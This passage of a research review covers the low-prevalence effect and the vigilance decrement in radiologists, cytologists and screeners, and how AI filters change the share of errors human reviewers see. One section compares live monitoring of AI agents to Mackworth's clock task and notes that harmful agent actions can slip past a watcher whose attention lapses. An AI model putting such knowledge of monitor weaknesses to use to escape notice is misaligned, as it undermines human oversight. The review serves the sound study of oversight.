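The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The laboratory figure excludes cases that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pattern was the same when Evans and colleagues restricted the clinical readings to the six radiologists who did both parts, although this left only 41% of the readings.

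The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so a difference in effort would have reduced clinical misses. That is a fair answer about effort, but false alarms also had worse consequences in the clinic. Recalling a healthy woman means a worrying wait and further tests for her, while a false alarm in the laboratory affects no patient. A radiologist who wants to spare healthy women would require stronger evidence before recalling anyone in the clinic, whatever the prevalence, and this would produce the same pattern of more misses and fewer false alarms.

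The working conditions also differed, since a three-hour session devoted to 100 cases is not much like a normal day's reading. Any interruptions or time pressure in the clinic would have added to the misses there.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal experiment is impossible. Radiologists would notice at once if half of the women in a screening clinic suddenly had cancer. A laboratory version with 1% prevalence would require each radiologist to read thousands of normal mammograms.

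They also point out that the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found 7 of them, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one. This is good evidence that the clinical reader could have found the 7. It is weaker evidence for the 8, because each cancer had one reader in the clinic and up to six in the laboratory, so at least one laboratory reader would probably have found most of them even without a prevalence effect.

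Wolfe notes that the 30% miss rate is within the 20% to 30% that researchers estimate for breast screening in general, and suggests that perhaps half of all screening misses are due to low prevalence. This is best read as a rough guess, because it attributes the whole gap between clinic and laboratory to prevalence and relies on 50 cancers that a radiologist selected to cover different types and levels of difficulty. Some of the mammograms were taken one or two years before the cancer was found, and a radiologist had read them as normal at the time. The choice of images doesn't bias the comparison between clinic and laboratory, since both used the same ones, but it does make the 30% a poor estimate of how many cancers radiologists normally miss.

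### Cytologists in one setting

A study of cervical screening avoids the problem of comparing two settings. In 2011 Evans and colleagues showed photographs of cells to cytologists (specialists who examine cell samples for signs of disease) in Boston and South Wales. Abnormalities appeared in half of the photographs in some tests and in only 2% or 5% in others. Wolfe describes the results as similar to those in mammography, where misses rose when abnormalities were rare.

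The cytologists knew in every condition that no patient depended on their answers, so the difference can't come from moving between real work and an experiment. One weakness of the study is that each photograph showed only a few cells, whereas an actual sample can contain many thousands. With so much less to search, the experiment mainly tested how cytologists judge the cells in front of them, and probably not whether they stop before reaching the abnormal ones. Abnormalities were also still far more common than in real screening, where Evans and colleagues put the prevalence at about 0.3%.

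The two studies complement each other fairly well, since the mammography study has realistic work but a poor comparison, and the cytology study has a good comparison but unrealistic work.

### Radiologists who seemed unaffected

In 2003, Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory study of radiologists and found that it did not change the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This is the result people most often cite against the claim that experts show the low-prevalence effect.

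To draw such a curve, researchers ask readers how confident they are that each image is abnormal. They then work out the catch rate and the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off on the confidence scale and plot one against the other. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. If the impressions from both kinds of image follow normal curves with the same spread,

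$$\text{area} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The criterion doesn't appear in this formula. The ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 has an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 throughout, even though its catch rate fell from 84% to 10% as targets became rare. A reader could miss almost every rare cancer and still get the same score, as long as the cancers looked a little more suspicious to them than the normal images.

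So an unchanged area under the ROC curve is what one would expect if low prevalence makes readers stricter about calling a case abnormal but no worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Evans and colleagues report that Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift of criterion. A rating also differs from the decision a screening radiologist has to make, which is whether to recall the woman.

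The 2003 result is still evidence against a large decline in how thoroughly radiologists search, at least in a laboratory. If they had often stopped before reaching the abnormality, they would have given those images low ratings and the area under the ROC curve would have shrunk, but it didn't. The result is weaker evidence about screening clinics, because it is hard to get experts to read enough normal images to bring prevalence near 1%.

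The other negative result is more of a challenge. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) asked ten radiologists and ten novices to look for three kinds of lesion in lung CT images. Each person judged 2,000 images, each shown for at most one second. A bulla (an air pocket, usually harmless if there is only one) appeared in 40% of the images, a ground-glass nodule (a hazy spot that can be an early cancer) in 8%, and a cancer in 2%. The researchers did not tell the participants these proportions.

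| | Bulla, 40% | Ground-glass nodule, 8% | Cancer, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' miss rate | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Novices' miss rate | 6.7% | 8.7% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the *common* lesion most often. The novices' miss rates rose as the lesions became rarer, but the differences were not statistically significant. The radiologists' false-alarm rate stayed between 0.2% and 0.6%, so their high catch rate did not come from reporting everything.

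Nakashima and colleagues attribute this partly to radiologists' knowledge of how serious each lesion is. Radiologists often don't mention a single bulla even when they see it, but they follow up every suspected cancer. If years of practice have taught them to prioritize serious lesions, that habit could offset some of the effect of rarity.

However, the task was very easy. The lesions were black, grey and white circles, larger than the blood vessels around them, so that novices could do the task too. The radiologists' d′ was above 4, and they missed only about 6 of 400 cancers in total, which leaves almost no room for a prevalence effect to show. Half of the images also contained some lesion, so the radiologists had no reason to expect a normal image. The high proportion of lesions can't be the whole explanation, because Nakashima and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar mixture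 in which people did seem to miss the rarer targets more often. The safest reading is that experts can resist the effect when a target is both serious and conspicuous, but the cancers that radiologists miss in screening are often small and unclear.

### How large the effect is in experts

Only the mammography study gives miss rates for experts doing their actual job, so any estimate of the effect's size depends heavily on it. Readers can also use these rates to check whether the radiologists became stricter about what they called cancer or worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

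| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| Criterion | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Discriminability ($d_a$) | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The last row is there because d′ assumes that bad items vary as much as good ones in how suspicious they look. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, note that recent experiments on prevalence cast doubt on this for tasks like baggage and medical screening. Those experiments favour another measure,

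$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl[\,z(H) - s\,z(F)\,\bigr]$$

with $s$ set to 0.6, where $s$ is the spread of the good items divided by the spread of the bad ones. When $s$ is below 1, someone who merely becomes stricter will appear to gain d′, so a real loss of discriminability can go unnoticed.

The radiologists were clearly stricter in the clinic. The difference of 0.44 in the criterion is about three times its standard error, if we treat all readings as independent. They also seem to have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from normal tissue, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The drop in d′ is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance, while the drop in $d_a$ is about two standard errors. The study had 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, each read once in the clinic, which is too few to tell whether the radiologists really were worse at this.

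If we take the figures at face value, changing only the criterion and holding d′ at its average of 1.6 would have lowered the catch rate from about 86% to 74%. That is 12 of the 18 percentage points, or two thirds of the effect. The rest could come from less thorough searching, distractions in the clinic or chance. Gur found no change in ROC area, which makes it less likely that rarity itself made the radiologists much worse at telling the images apart.

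The radiologists also raised their criterion far less than an ideal reviewer would. When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, an ideal reviewer who has a d′ of 1.6 and keeps the same relative weights on misses and false alarms should raise the criterion by $\ln(99)/1.6$, or about 2.9. The radiologists raised theirs by about 15% of that. If they had made the full shift from their laboratory criterion, they would have caught about 4% of the cancers in the clinic. But the young adults in Fleck and Mitroff's study shifted nearly as much as the ideal reviewer.

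Nakashima and colleagues' results suggest that radiologists may have learned to resist the effect of rarity because they know what a missed cancer means. Alternatively, one session of 100 cases may have been too short to undo habits from years of screening. If so, the radiologists were still too strict in the laboratory, and the true effect of prevalence is larger than 18 points. However, false alarms have more serious consequences in the clinic, which would make the effect look larger than it is. Until someone can separate these influences, a rough doubling of the miss rate is a reasonable working estimate for experts who search for subtle and very rare targets. Most of that increase probably comes from a stricter criterion.

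## The vigilance decrement: how detection falls with time on task

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection over time while targets remain equally common. People easily confuse it with the low-prevalence effect because both lead to misses in long, dull jobs. But the low-prevalence effect depends on how common targets are, not on time, and can affect even the first items if reviewers already know that targets are rare. These invented catch rates show how either could occur without the other.

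| Prevalence | Low-prevalence effect only, first half-hour | Low-prevalence effect only, last half-hour | Vigilance decrement only, first half-hour | Vigilance decrement only, last half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 1% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 70% |

If reviewers caught 90% of errors in a short training session full of planted errors but 70% at the end of a long shift of real work, either low prevalence or time on task could explain the drop. Telling the two effects apart requires varying prevalence and time separately.

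In a 1969 experiment described in Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Baddeley and Colquhoun varied how often targets appeared. Every two seconds people saw a row of six disks, and they had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained such a disk. People made fewer correct reports and fewer false alarms when targets were rarer, and both also tended to decline as the session went on. Their criterion for reporting a target rose a little over time, more so when targets were rare, while discriminability (d′) stayed the same. The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement can therefore occur together, and rarity can make the decline over time somewhat worse.

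Rare targets don't necessarily make people less alert. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watched 35 colour-changing disks for 15 minutes and missed a larger share of the targets when 10 appeared than when 60 did. In a later experiment in the series, participants also had to detect flashes, as a measure of vigilance. They again missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, but their vigilance was no lower.

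### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In a brief wartime report, operators' detection dropped after 30 minutes when they searched for submarines and after 45 minutes when they searched for aircraft.

In Mackworth's laboratory version, air force observers spent two hours watching a clock hand move in steps and reported whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that performance dropped after half an hour, and that the results led to a recommendation to limit shifts to 30 minutes in tasks that need constant vigilance.

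Klein and Feltmate report that urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect on the decline, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. This suggests that the observers weren't simply failing to try hard enough, since a reminder should then have helped.

The task demands an unusual amount of attention. The double jump is over in an instant, and observers cannot slow the hand or look at the jump again. They must also compare each jump with their memory of an ordinary one.

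### What makes the decline steeper

Later researchers varied these features. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detection does not decline when targets stay in view. For brief targets, he expected discriminability to fall when events came quickly and the criterion for reporting a target to become stricter when they came slowly.

Raja Parasuraman classified the existing studies in 1979 and found that discriminability fell only where events came quickly and observers had to judge each one against a remembered standard. He then tested this with sounds played 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Some people heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder, which required remembering the usual loudness. Others heard bursts of noise and had to notice when one contained a tone, which didn't. Catch rates and false-alarm rates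 fell in all four combinations of speed and task, but discriminability fell only for the fast series of tones.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that discriminability fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. One of the largest average losses, though based on only seven conditions, was in slow tasks that needed no memory and required judging a physical feature such as brightness or loudness. On Parasuraman's account, these tasks should have shown no loss. In some kinds of task, the loss also grew steeply as events came faster. Speed and memory therefore seem to make the decrement worse without being necessary for it.

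### Lost discriminability, a stricter criterion or lapses

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Resource theory, which Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended in 2008, holds that monitoring is hard mental work and gradually uses up the capacity people need to tell targets from non-targets, so discriminability should fall. The main alternatives are that people demand more evidence as time goes on, or that they more often stop attending to the task altogether.

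Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the apparent loss of discriminability is an artefact of easy tasks in which people make almost no false alarms. For example, suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 5 while a stricter criterion lowers the catch rate from 84% to 69%. With 200 non-targets in each period, the observer will almost certainly raise no false alarms in either, so the usual correction for zero false alarms sets the rate at 1 in 400 both times. The calculated d′ then drops from 3.8 to 3.3, although the observer can still tell targets from non-targets equally well.

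Thomson's group tested the idea by asking people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. In one condition, the stream included lures, words for creatures without four legs, which caused more false alarms. Discriminability seemed to fall when the researchers counted all non-targets together. When they compared only targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter, but discriminability did not fall.

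Fraulini (2017) objected in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* that these analyses don't capture how changes in criterion and discriminability can show up in signal detection theory. Klein and Feltmate agree with the critics that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the literature. A 1963 experiment by Jane Mackworth and Taylor is hard to explain by criterion alone, because discriminability fell over time even when observers had to choose between alternatives and their readiness to say yes could not matter.

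It could still have fallen because observers sometimes stopped paying attention. A d′ calculated from catches and false alarms can't distinguish this from a real loss of discriminability, so in 2021 McCarley and Yamani proposed varying the strength of the targets and plotting how often people report them at each strength. A version of this model appears in work by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*:

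$$P(\text{report}) = (1-\lambda)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\kappa}{\tau}\right) + \lambda\,\pi$$

Here $x$ is the strength of the evidence, $\kappa$ is the cut-off above which an attentive person reports a target, and $\tau$ is the amount of noise in that person's judgement. The lapse rate $\lambda$ is the share of items that arrive while the person isn't attending, and $\pi$ is how often they guess "target" in that state.

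Each kind of decline changes the curve differently. A stricter criterion moves it sideways because people need stronger evidence. A loss of discriminability makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve because people miss even blatant targets. Someone who lapses on a tenth of the items, and never guesses "target" during a lapse, can't catch more than 90% of targets, however obvious they are.

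McCarley and Yamani's own data showed all three changes. Later results have mostly favoured the criterion and lapses:

- *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* applied the method to existing data from 553 people. Klein and Feltmate report that evidence for lapses replaced the earlier evidence for lost discriminability.
- *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* describes two online experiments with 102 and 192 people. Criteria became stricter and lapses more common, with no strong evidence either way on discriminability.
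- *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people with noisy displays at 40 per minute, conditions meant to encourage a loss of discriminability. The data were decisively against one.

The last two studies used much the same task, judging the distance between two small marks, so they don't rule out a loss of discriminability in other tasks or after two hours at a radar screen. But a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses are now much better supported as general causes. Lapses also explain the effect of the telephone call in Mackworth's study better than exhaustion does, since a call can bring someone's attention back but hardly gives them a rest.

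Observers may adopt a stricter criterion partly because they overestimate how common targets are at first, then learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate summarise an analysis of 30 studies that found strong support for this explanation. If so, part of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect developing during the session. Reviewers who know the prevalence from the start might show less of a decline, but only because they would be strict from the first item.

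### Judgements about numbers and documents

Most of this research used simple sights and sounds, whereas document reviewers have to judge meaning. Gyles and colleagues came a little closer to that by having 180 people act as cybersecurity officers. Participants saw a new set of four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds and used the average to decide whether network activity was normal or malicious. A fifth of the sets indicated malicious activity, and the task lasted 12 minutes.

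The catch rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, which could easily be chance. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but people also became better at estimating the averages, which partly made up for the lapses. Other studies of judgements about symbols have had very mixed results. In a 1984 study, detection improved over time when the rule for spotting a target was complex.

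Gyles and colleagues tested people for only twelve minutes, and at 20% prevalence the targets were not rare, so the study can't show that people could sustain their performance for a whole afternoon. However, the participants worked at a fast pace they couldn't control, which should have encouraged a decrement. Reviewers who can take as long as they like over each document have less reason to decline with time, at least within a short session.

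### Airport screeners and air traffic

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. Before their 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four field studies of time on task, compared with 608 publications on the vigilance decrement in the Medline database. One was the wartime radar report, which gave few details of its methods and did not state the number of operators. In another, 16 radar operators worked with simulated data mixed into live air traffic and showed no decrement.

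The airport study compared baggage screeners who worked their usual 20 minutes with colleagues who could continue for up to 60 minutes and choose when to take a break. Both groups caught the same percentage of simulated threats. Among 22 screeners, there was little sign of a decline over time when bags came at a low or medium rate, but a decline developed when the rate was high.

The study had only 22 participants, too few to rule out a moderate decline, and screeners who felt tired could stop before the hour was up. It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of making everyone work for 60 minutes. Still, the results suggest that the pace of the work matters at least as much as its length, which is consistent with the laboratory findings on event rate.

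### Reading mammograms in reverse

The largest test took place in the English breast screening programme. The two readers of each woman's mammograms usually work through a batch from the same clinic in the same order. If attention fades during the batch, both will be least attentive for the same women. If one reader reversed the order, that reader would see those women's mammograms early in the batch, before attention fades, so the two readers together should find more cancers.

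Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomised 37,724 batches from 46 screening centres to a second reading in the same order as the first or in the opposite order. The analysis covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same, a difference well within what chance could produce.

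Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also looked at individual readers, because that comparison alone would not prove that readers stay equally sharp. The odds that the first reader detected a cancer were nearly the same for the 40th case as for the first (a ratio of 0.987, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.05), but the share of women whom the reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. They had not planned this analysis, but with more than a million readings the fall in recalls is hard to dismiss.

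One objection is that the batches were short, with a median of 35 cases. Reading 40 cases takes about 20 to 30 minutes, which is roughly when performance began to drop in Mackworth's experiment. The 2024 analysis of the trial's data addressed this by combining batches that a reader had worked through without a break of at least 20 minutes. It followed readers for up to 200 cases, which took most of them more than two hours, and counted cancers found within three years of screening.

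Again the catch rate did not change significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Recalls fell whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, so the order of the women can't explain the result.

These findings rule out a large decline in detection but not a small one. Each additional five cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by an estimated 0.998, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, that compounds to about 4% lower odds of detection, though anything from 11% lower to 2% higher would fit the data.

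Norwegian screening records, covering 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, show a decline of almost the same size. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers (0.2 per 1,000 women) and made 19% fewer false-positive recalls (10 per 1,000). Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast this with their own result, but the two estimates are compatible. If time on task caused the whole change, radiologists recalled 50 fewer healthy women for each additional cancer they missed. The Norwegian study couldn't establish that time on task was the cause, because radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later and higher-risk women may have come earlier in the batches.

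A slightly stricter criterion could by itself produce a decline of this size. In the first session of a working day, English readers' false-alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases to 3.5% after the 90th. If a reader who catches 80% of cancers tightens their criterion by the same amount, with no loss of discriminability, they will catch about 76%, or 5% fewer cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues likewise propose that time on task affects readers much as low prevalence does, by making them stricter and quicker to end a search.

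The readers also chose when to stop. In the 2024 analysis, recalls fell in the same way in sessions of every length, so the fall isn't just a difference between fast and slow readers. But a reader who feels tired may take a break after 60 cases and continue to 200 on a better day. The results apply to experts who control their own breaks, and people who have to keep going might do worse.

### Watching an agent and reading a queue

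Checking an AI can resemble either the clock test or mammogram reading. The closest match to the clock test is live monitoring of an AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions on its own to complete a task. The person watching usually has nothing to do, a harmful action may scroll past in seconds, and the agent sets the pace.

| Job | Who sets the pace | How long the evidence stays in view | Risk of a decline over time |
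|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | The clock | An instant | High |
| Watching an agent run | The agent | Seconds, unless the watcher pauses or scrolls back | Probably high |
| Approving an agent's actions one by one | The agent and the reviewer | Until the reviewer answers | Uncertain |
| Reading a queue of scans or documents | The reviewer | As long as the reviewer needs | Probably low |

None of these experiments involved an agent, so the ratings for AI work are inferred from the features of each job. Rarity would make live monitoring even harder. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025) found that people who watched a changing display missed more of the rarer target events. Giving them occasional red circles to respond to, an idea borrowed from lifeguarding, did not reduce those misses and made people miss more of the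 common targets.

Approving an agent's actions one by one is less like the clock task because the agent waits for an answer, although there is some evidence that catch rates fall over a session. If the watcher reads a log afterwards, the job is more like reading a queue, but a harmful action may already have taken effect by then.

Queue readers have more protection against the vigilance decrement, but they can still miss rare errors from the first item onwards. They lose some of that protection if they can't set the pace in practice. Someone who has to clear 400 drafts by five o'clock is in much the same position as the baggage screeners at the high rate, whose detection fell with time.

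## How an AI filter changes the share of errors a reviewer sees

An AI filter can make errors rarer or more common among the items a reviewer sees, depending on whether the reviewer gets the items the filter passed or the ones it flagged.

### One filter, two piles

Suppose 100,000 items arrive and 1,000 of them are bad. The filter flags 95% of the bad items, but also 10% of the good ones.

| | All items | Flagged pile | Cleared pile |
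|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100,000 | 10,850 | 89,150 |
| Bad items | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 8.8% | 0.056% |
| Good items for each bad one | 99 | 10 | 1,782 |

Bad items are now almost nine times as common for someone who reads the flagged pile and about 18 times as rare for someone who reads the cleared pile. In general,

$$p_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{p\,s}{f}, \qquad p_{\text{cleared}} = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-f}$$

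where $p$ is the original prevalence, $s$ is the filter's catch rate and $f$ is the share of all items that it flags. In the example, 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.1085 gives 0.088. Because $s$ can't exceed 1, prevalence in the flagged pile can't rise by more than a factor of $1/f$. A filter that flags a fifth of everything can make bad items at most five times as common.

The filter's false alarms mainly affect prevalence in the flagged pile. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the good items instead of 10%, prevalence in that pile would rise to 49%, while prevalence in the cleared pile would barely change. Prevalence in the cleared pile depends on how many bad items the filter misses, so halving the misses halves prevalence there.

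Reading only the flagged pile cuts the work by 89%, compared with 11% for reading only the cleared pile. Reviewing the cleared pile therefore makes most sense where somebody has to read the items anyway, as with email.

### When the pair does worse than the human alone

A reviewer can catch a smaller share of the errors that remain while far fewer errors get through in total. Suppose the reviewer would catch 70% of the bad items without a filter, and so miss 300. Now the AI blocks everything in the flagged pile and the human reads the cleared pile. Even if the human stops looking and misses all 50 bad items there, total misses have fallen from 300 to 50. (The AI has also blocked 9,900 good items, a cost that this comparison leaves out.)

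Let $h$ be the human's catch rate without the filter and $h'$ their catch rate on the cleared pile. The pair misses more than the human alone only when

$$(1-s)(1-h') > 1-h$$

Suppose a filter catches a share $s$ of bad items, and a human reviewer catches a share $h'$ of the bad items that the filter passes. Together they miss a share $(1-s)(1-h')$ of all bad items. This can't be larger than $1-s$, so the pair can do worse than a human reviewing everything alone only if the filter catches a smaller share of bad items than that human's share, $h$. In that case, the pair misses as many bad items as the human alone when $h' = (h-s)/(1-s)$, and more when $h'$ is lower.

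| Out of 1,000 bad items | No filter | Filter catches 95% | Filter catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the reviewer | 1,000 | 50 | 400 |
| Missed if the reviewer still catches 70% | 300 | 15 | 120 |
| Missed if the reviewer catches 25% | – | 37 or 38 | 300 |
| Missed if the reviewer catches none | – | 50 | 400 |

With the stronger filter, the pair never does worse. With the weaker one, it does worse if $h'$ falls below 25%.

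Rarity alone probably won't cause such a large fall, because a weak filter doesn't make bad items much rarer. If the filter that catches 60% of bad items also flags 10% of good ones, prevalence in the cleared pile is 0.45%, a little under half the original rate. A study by Evans and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect. Radiologists in the study caught 70% of the planted cancers in the clinic, where their criterion was 0.44 higher than in the laboratory. The odds of cancer were 99 times as high in the laboratory. If their criterion rises in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the odds, they would catch about 67% of the bad items in this cleared pile. If they adjusted as fully as an ideal reviewer, they would still catch 47%.

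For the stronger filter, the same calculations give 60% and 6%. The second figure is very poor, but it applies to only 50 items. Both figures are extrapolated from one small study, and the figure for an ideal reviewer depends on how well the reviewer can tell the items apart. Still, a filter that makes errors extremely rare leaves few for the reviewer to miss. The pair would usually do worse than the human alone only if something besides rarity lowered the catch rate, such as the reviewer skimming because they trust the filter.

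If the reviewer reads only the flagged pile and nobody reads the rest, the overall catch rate is $s$ times the reviewer's catch rate on flagged items. With the stronger filter, the reviewer has to catch more than 74% of the bad items in the flagged pile for the overall rate to exceed 70%. Higher prevalence should help, and by the same extrapolation the radiologists would catch about 77% of those items, or 73% of all bad items. With the weaker filter, the overall rate can't exceed 60%, however careful the reviewer is.

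### Harder errors and shared errors

These estimates treat the remaining errors as typical, but a filter tends to remove the easy errors first. *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security-software company Kaspersky, describes attackers who get past mail filters by hijacking a business partner's mailbox. A message from a real colleague's account gives the recipient little reason for suspicion either. Recipients will catch few of these messages even if they are as careful as ever and know how common attacks are.

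The size of this problem depends on how much the filter's misses overlap with the reviewer's. The weaker filter misses 400 of the 1,000 bad items, and the reviewer working alone would miss 300. If their misses are unrelated, the reviewer misses 30% of the 400, so 120 get past both. If the filter misses all 300 items that the reviewer would miss, then 300 get past both and $h'$ is 25%, the break-even point, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

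Shared errors alone can't push the pair beyond that point, because the human would have missed those items without the filter too. But they can use up the safety margin, so that even a slight fall in the reviewer's attention makes the pair worse than the human alone. The 67% above is therefore too optimistic for a filter whose mistakes resemble a person's.

A reviewer's low catch rate on the errors a filter lets through is therefore poor evidence of a low-prevalence effect, as is a failed covert test at an airport.

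The good items in the flagged pile are also harder to judge. Maguire and Dunn, who evaluated the projection of fake threats into checked-bag scanner images for the US Federal Aviation Administration, note that screeners must learn to tell innocent bags that set off the alarm from genuine threats. A block of cheese that a scanner mistakes for explosive may well look suspicious to a person too. The reviewer therefore benefits from higher prevalence but may be worse at telling good items from bad than with ordinary items.

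### Software that passes on uncertain cases

Some systems sort cases by confidence instead of suspicion. They decide the high-confidence cases and pass the rest to a person, an approach called learning to defer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems on chest X-rays, where 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the systems were set to pass on about 10% of the images, the human received 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. By the formula above, collapsed lungs were four to five times as common in the human's pile as in the full set. But the software still decided more than half of the collapsed-lung cases itself.

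Pesenti and colleagues then tested how such a skewed set of images affects people. They had 226 online participants classify 150 galaxy images that a deferral system had deferred to humans as smooth or not smooth. Depending on the group, 10%, 50% or 90% of the galaxies were smooth. Nobody received feedback during the task or learned the proportions.

Participants correctly identified 62% of the smooth galaxies when those made up 90% of the images, 72% when they made up half, and 79% when they made up 10%. The last two figures did not differ significantly, but the overall pattern reverses the low-prevalence effect, since participants did worst on smooth galaxies when they were most common. Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even mix, so after a long run of "smooth" answers they grew uneasy and wrongly switched to the other answer. They found this explanation by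 exploring the data, so it needs a separate test.

The result also fits the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, in which people without feedback widened a category as examples of it became scarce. The category of "smooth" galaxies has a fuzzy boundary, much like that of "blue" dots. A filter changes the mix of items, and reviewers who don't know the new mix may adjust their judgments in the wrong direction.

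### Email attacks at 1%, 5% and 20%

Sawyer and Hancock tested the claim that filtering makes people worse at spotting what gets through. Each participant did simulated clerical work on 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group, which meant 3, 15 or 60 attacks per person. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, as it did with rare contraband in Mitroff and Biggs's smartphone game.

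Sawyer and Hancock argue that as automation removes more attacks, the person becomes more likely to miss those that remain, which they call a "prevalence paradox".

The evidence for this is thin. According to Kaspersky, the participants were 33 students. If the groups were equal in size, the 1% group had 11 people who received only three attacks each. That is enough to detect a large difference but not to measure it well. Sawyer and Hancock also set the attack rates themselves, which isolates the effect of rarity but does not account for real filters tending to let through the hardest messages.

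Even if the effect is large, filtering still helps. If a filter reduces attacks from 60 to 3 and the recipient falls for all 3, they do no worse than someone who faces all 60 and catches 95% of them. The paradox concerns the share of attacks people catch, so it doesn't show that they are safer without a filter.

Kaspersky reports that the researchers also suggested criminals may know about the effect and deliberately attack less often. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who sends 3 messages instead of 60 is unlikely to get more victims. Sending fewer could still make sense for an attacker who needs only one victim and wants to avoid being noticed.

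Professionals who defend computer networks usually review the flagged pile. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) describes how detection software flags anything that resembles a known attack, and people then sort through the results, most of which are false positives. Attackers can disguise their code to resemble normal traffic, which may cause the software to flag more normal traffic. In the worked example, raising the filter's false-alarm rate from 10% to 20% would lower prevalence in the flagged pile from 8.8% to 4.6%, even with the same number of attacks.

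Sawyer and colleagues also had 24 volunteers watch a scrolling list of internet addresses for 40 minutes and look for entries that matched. The volunteers caught 72% of the matches when 5% of the updates contained one, and 83% when 20% did. Almost all of the difference came from the groups with the faster display.

| Matches caught | 5% of updates contain one | 20% of updates contain one |
|---|---|---|
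| 8 updates a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 updates a minute | 56% | 77% |

Each of the four groups had only six people, and the interaction between speed and rarity fell just short of statistical significance. If the interaction is real, a filter that lowers prevalence could do less harm when it also removes enough items to let people slow down. An inbox filter that catches a lot of spam might do this, but the filter in the worked example would not, because it leaves 89% of the items.

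### Airport bags that raise an alarm

Airport screeners increasingly review only the bags that an automated system has flagged. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, notes that explosives detection systems can clear some checked bags without a screener seeing the image. Cabin baggage screening is moving in the same direction. In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a representative of the manufacturer Smiths Detection describes "alarm-only viewing", in which operators see only the bags that the software flags as possible threats.

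Daniel (2023) reports that European regulators plan three standards for automatic detection, each requiring better detection and fewer random alarms than the last. The random alarms presumably ensure that screeners still see some bags in which the software found nothing.

Alarm-only viewing makes threats more common among the bags that screeners see, but real bombs are so rare that this does little to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Suppose, for illustration, that one bag in 10 million contains a bomb, and that the software flags a fifth of all bags and never misses a bomb. Prevalence rises fivefold, to one in 2 million. A screener who examines 200,000 images a year would then see a bomb about once in 10 years instead of once in 50. At either rate, a screener is unlikely to learn from experience how common bombs are, and nearly every alarm will be false.

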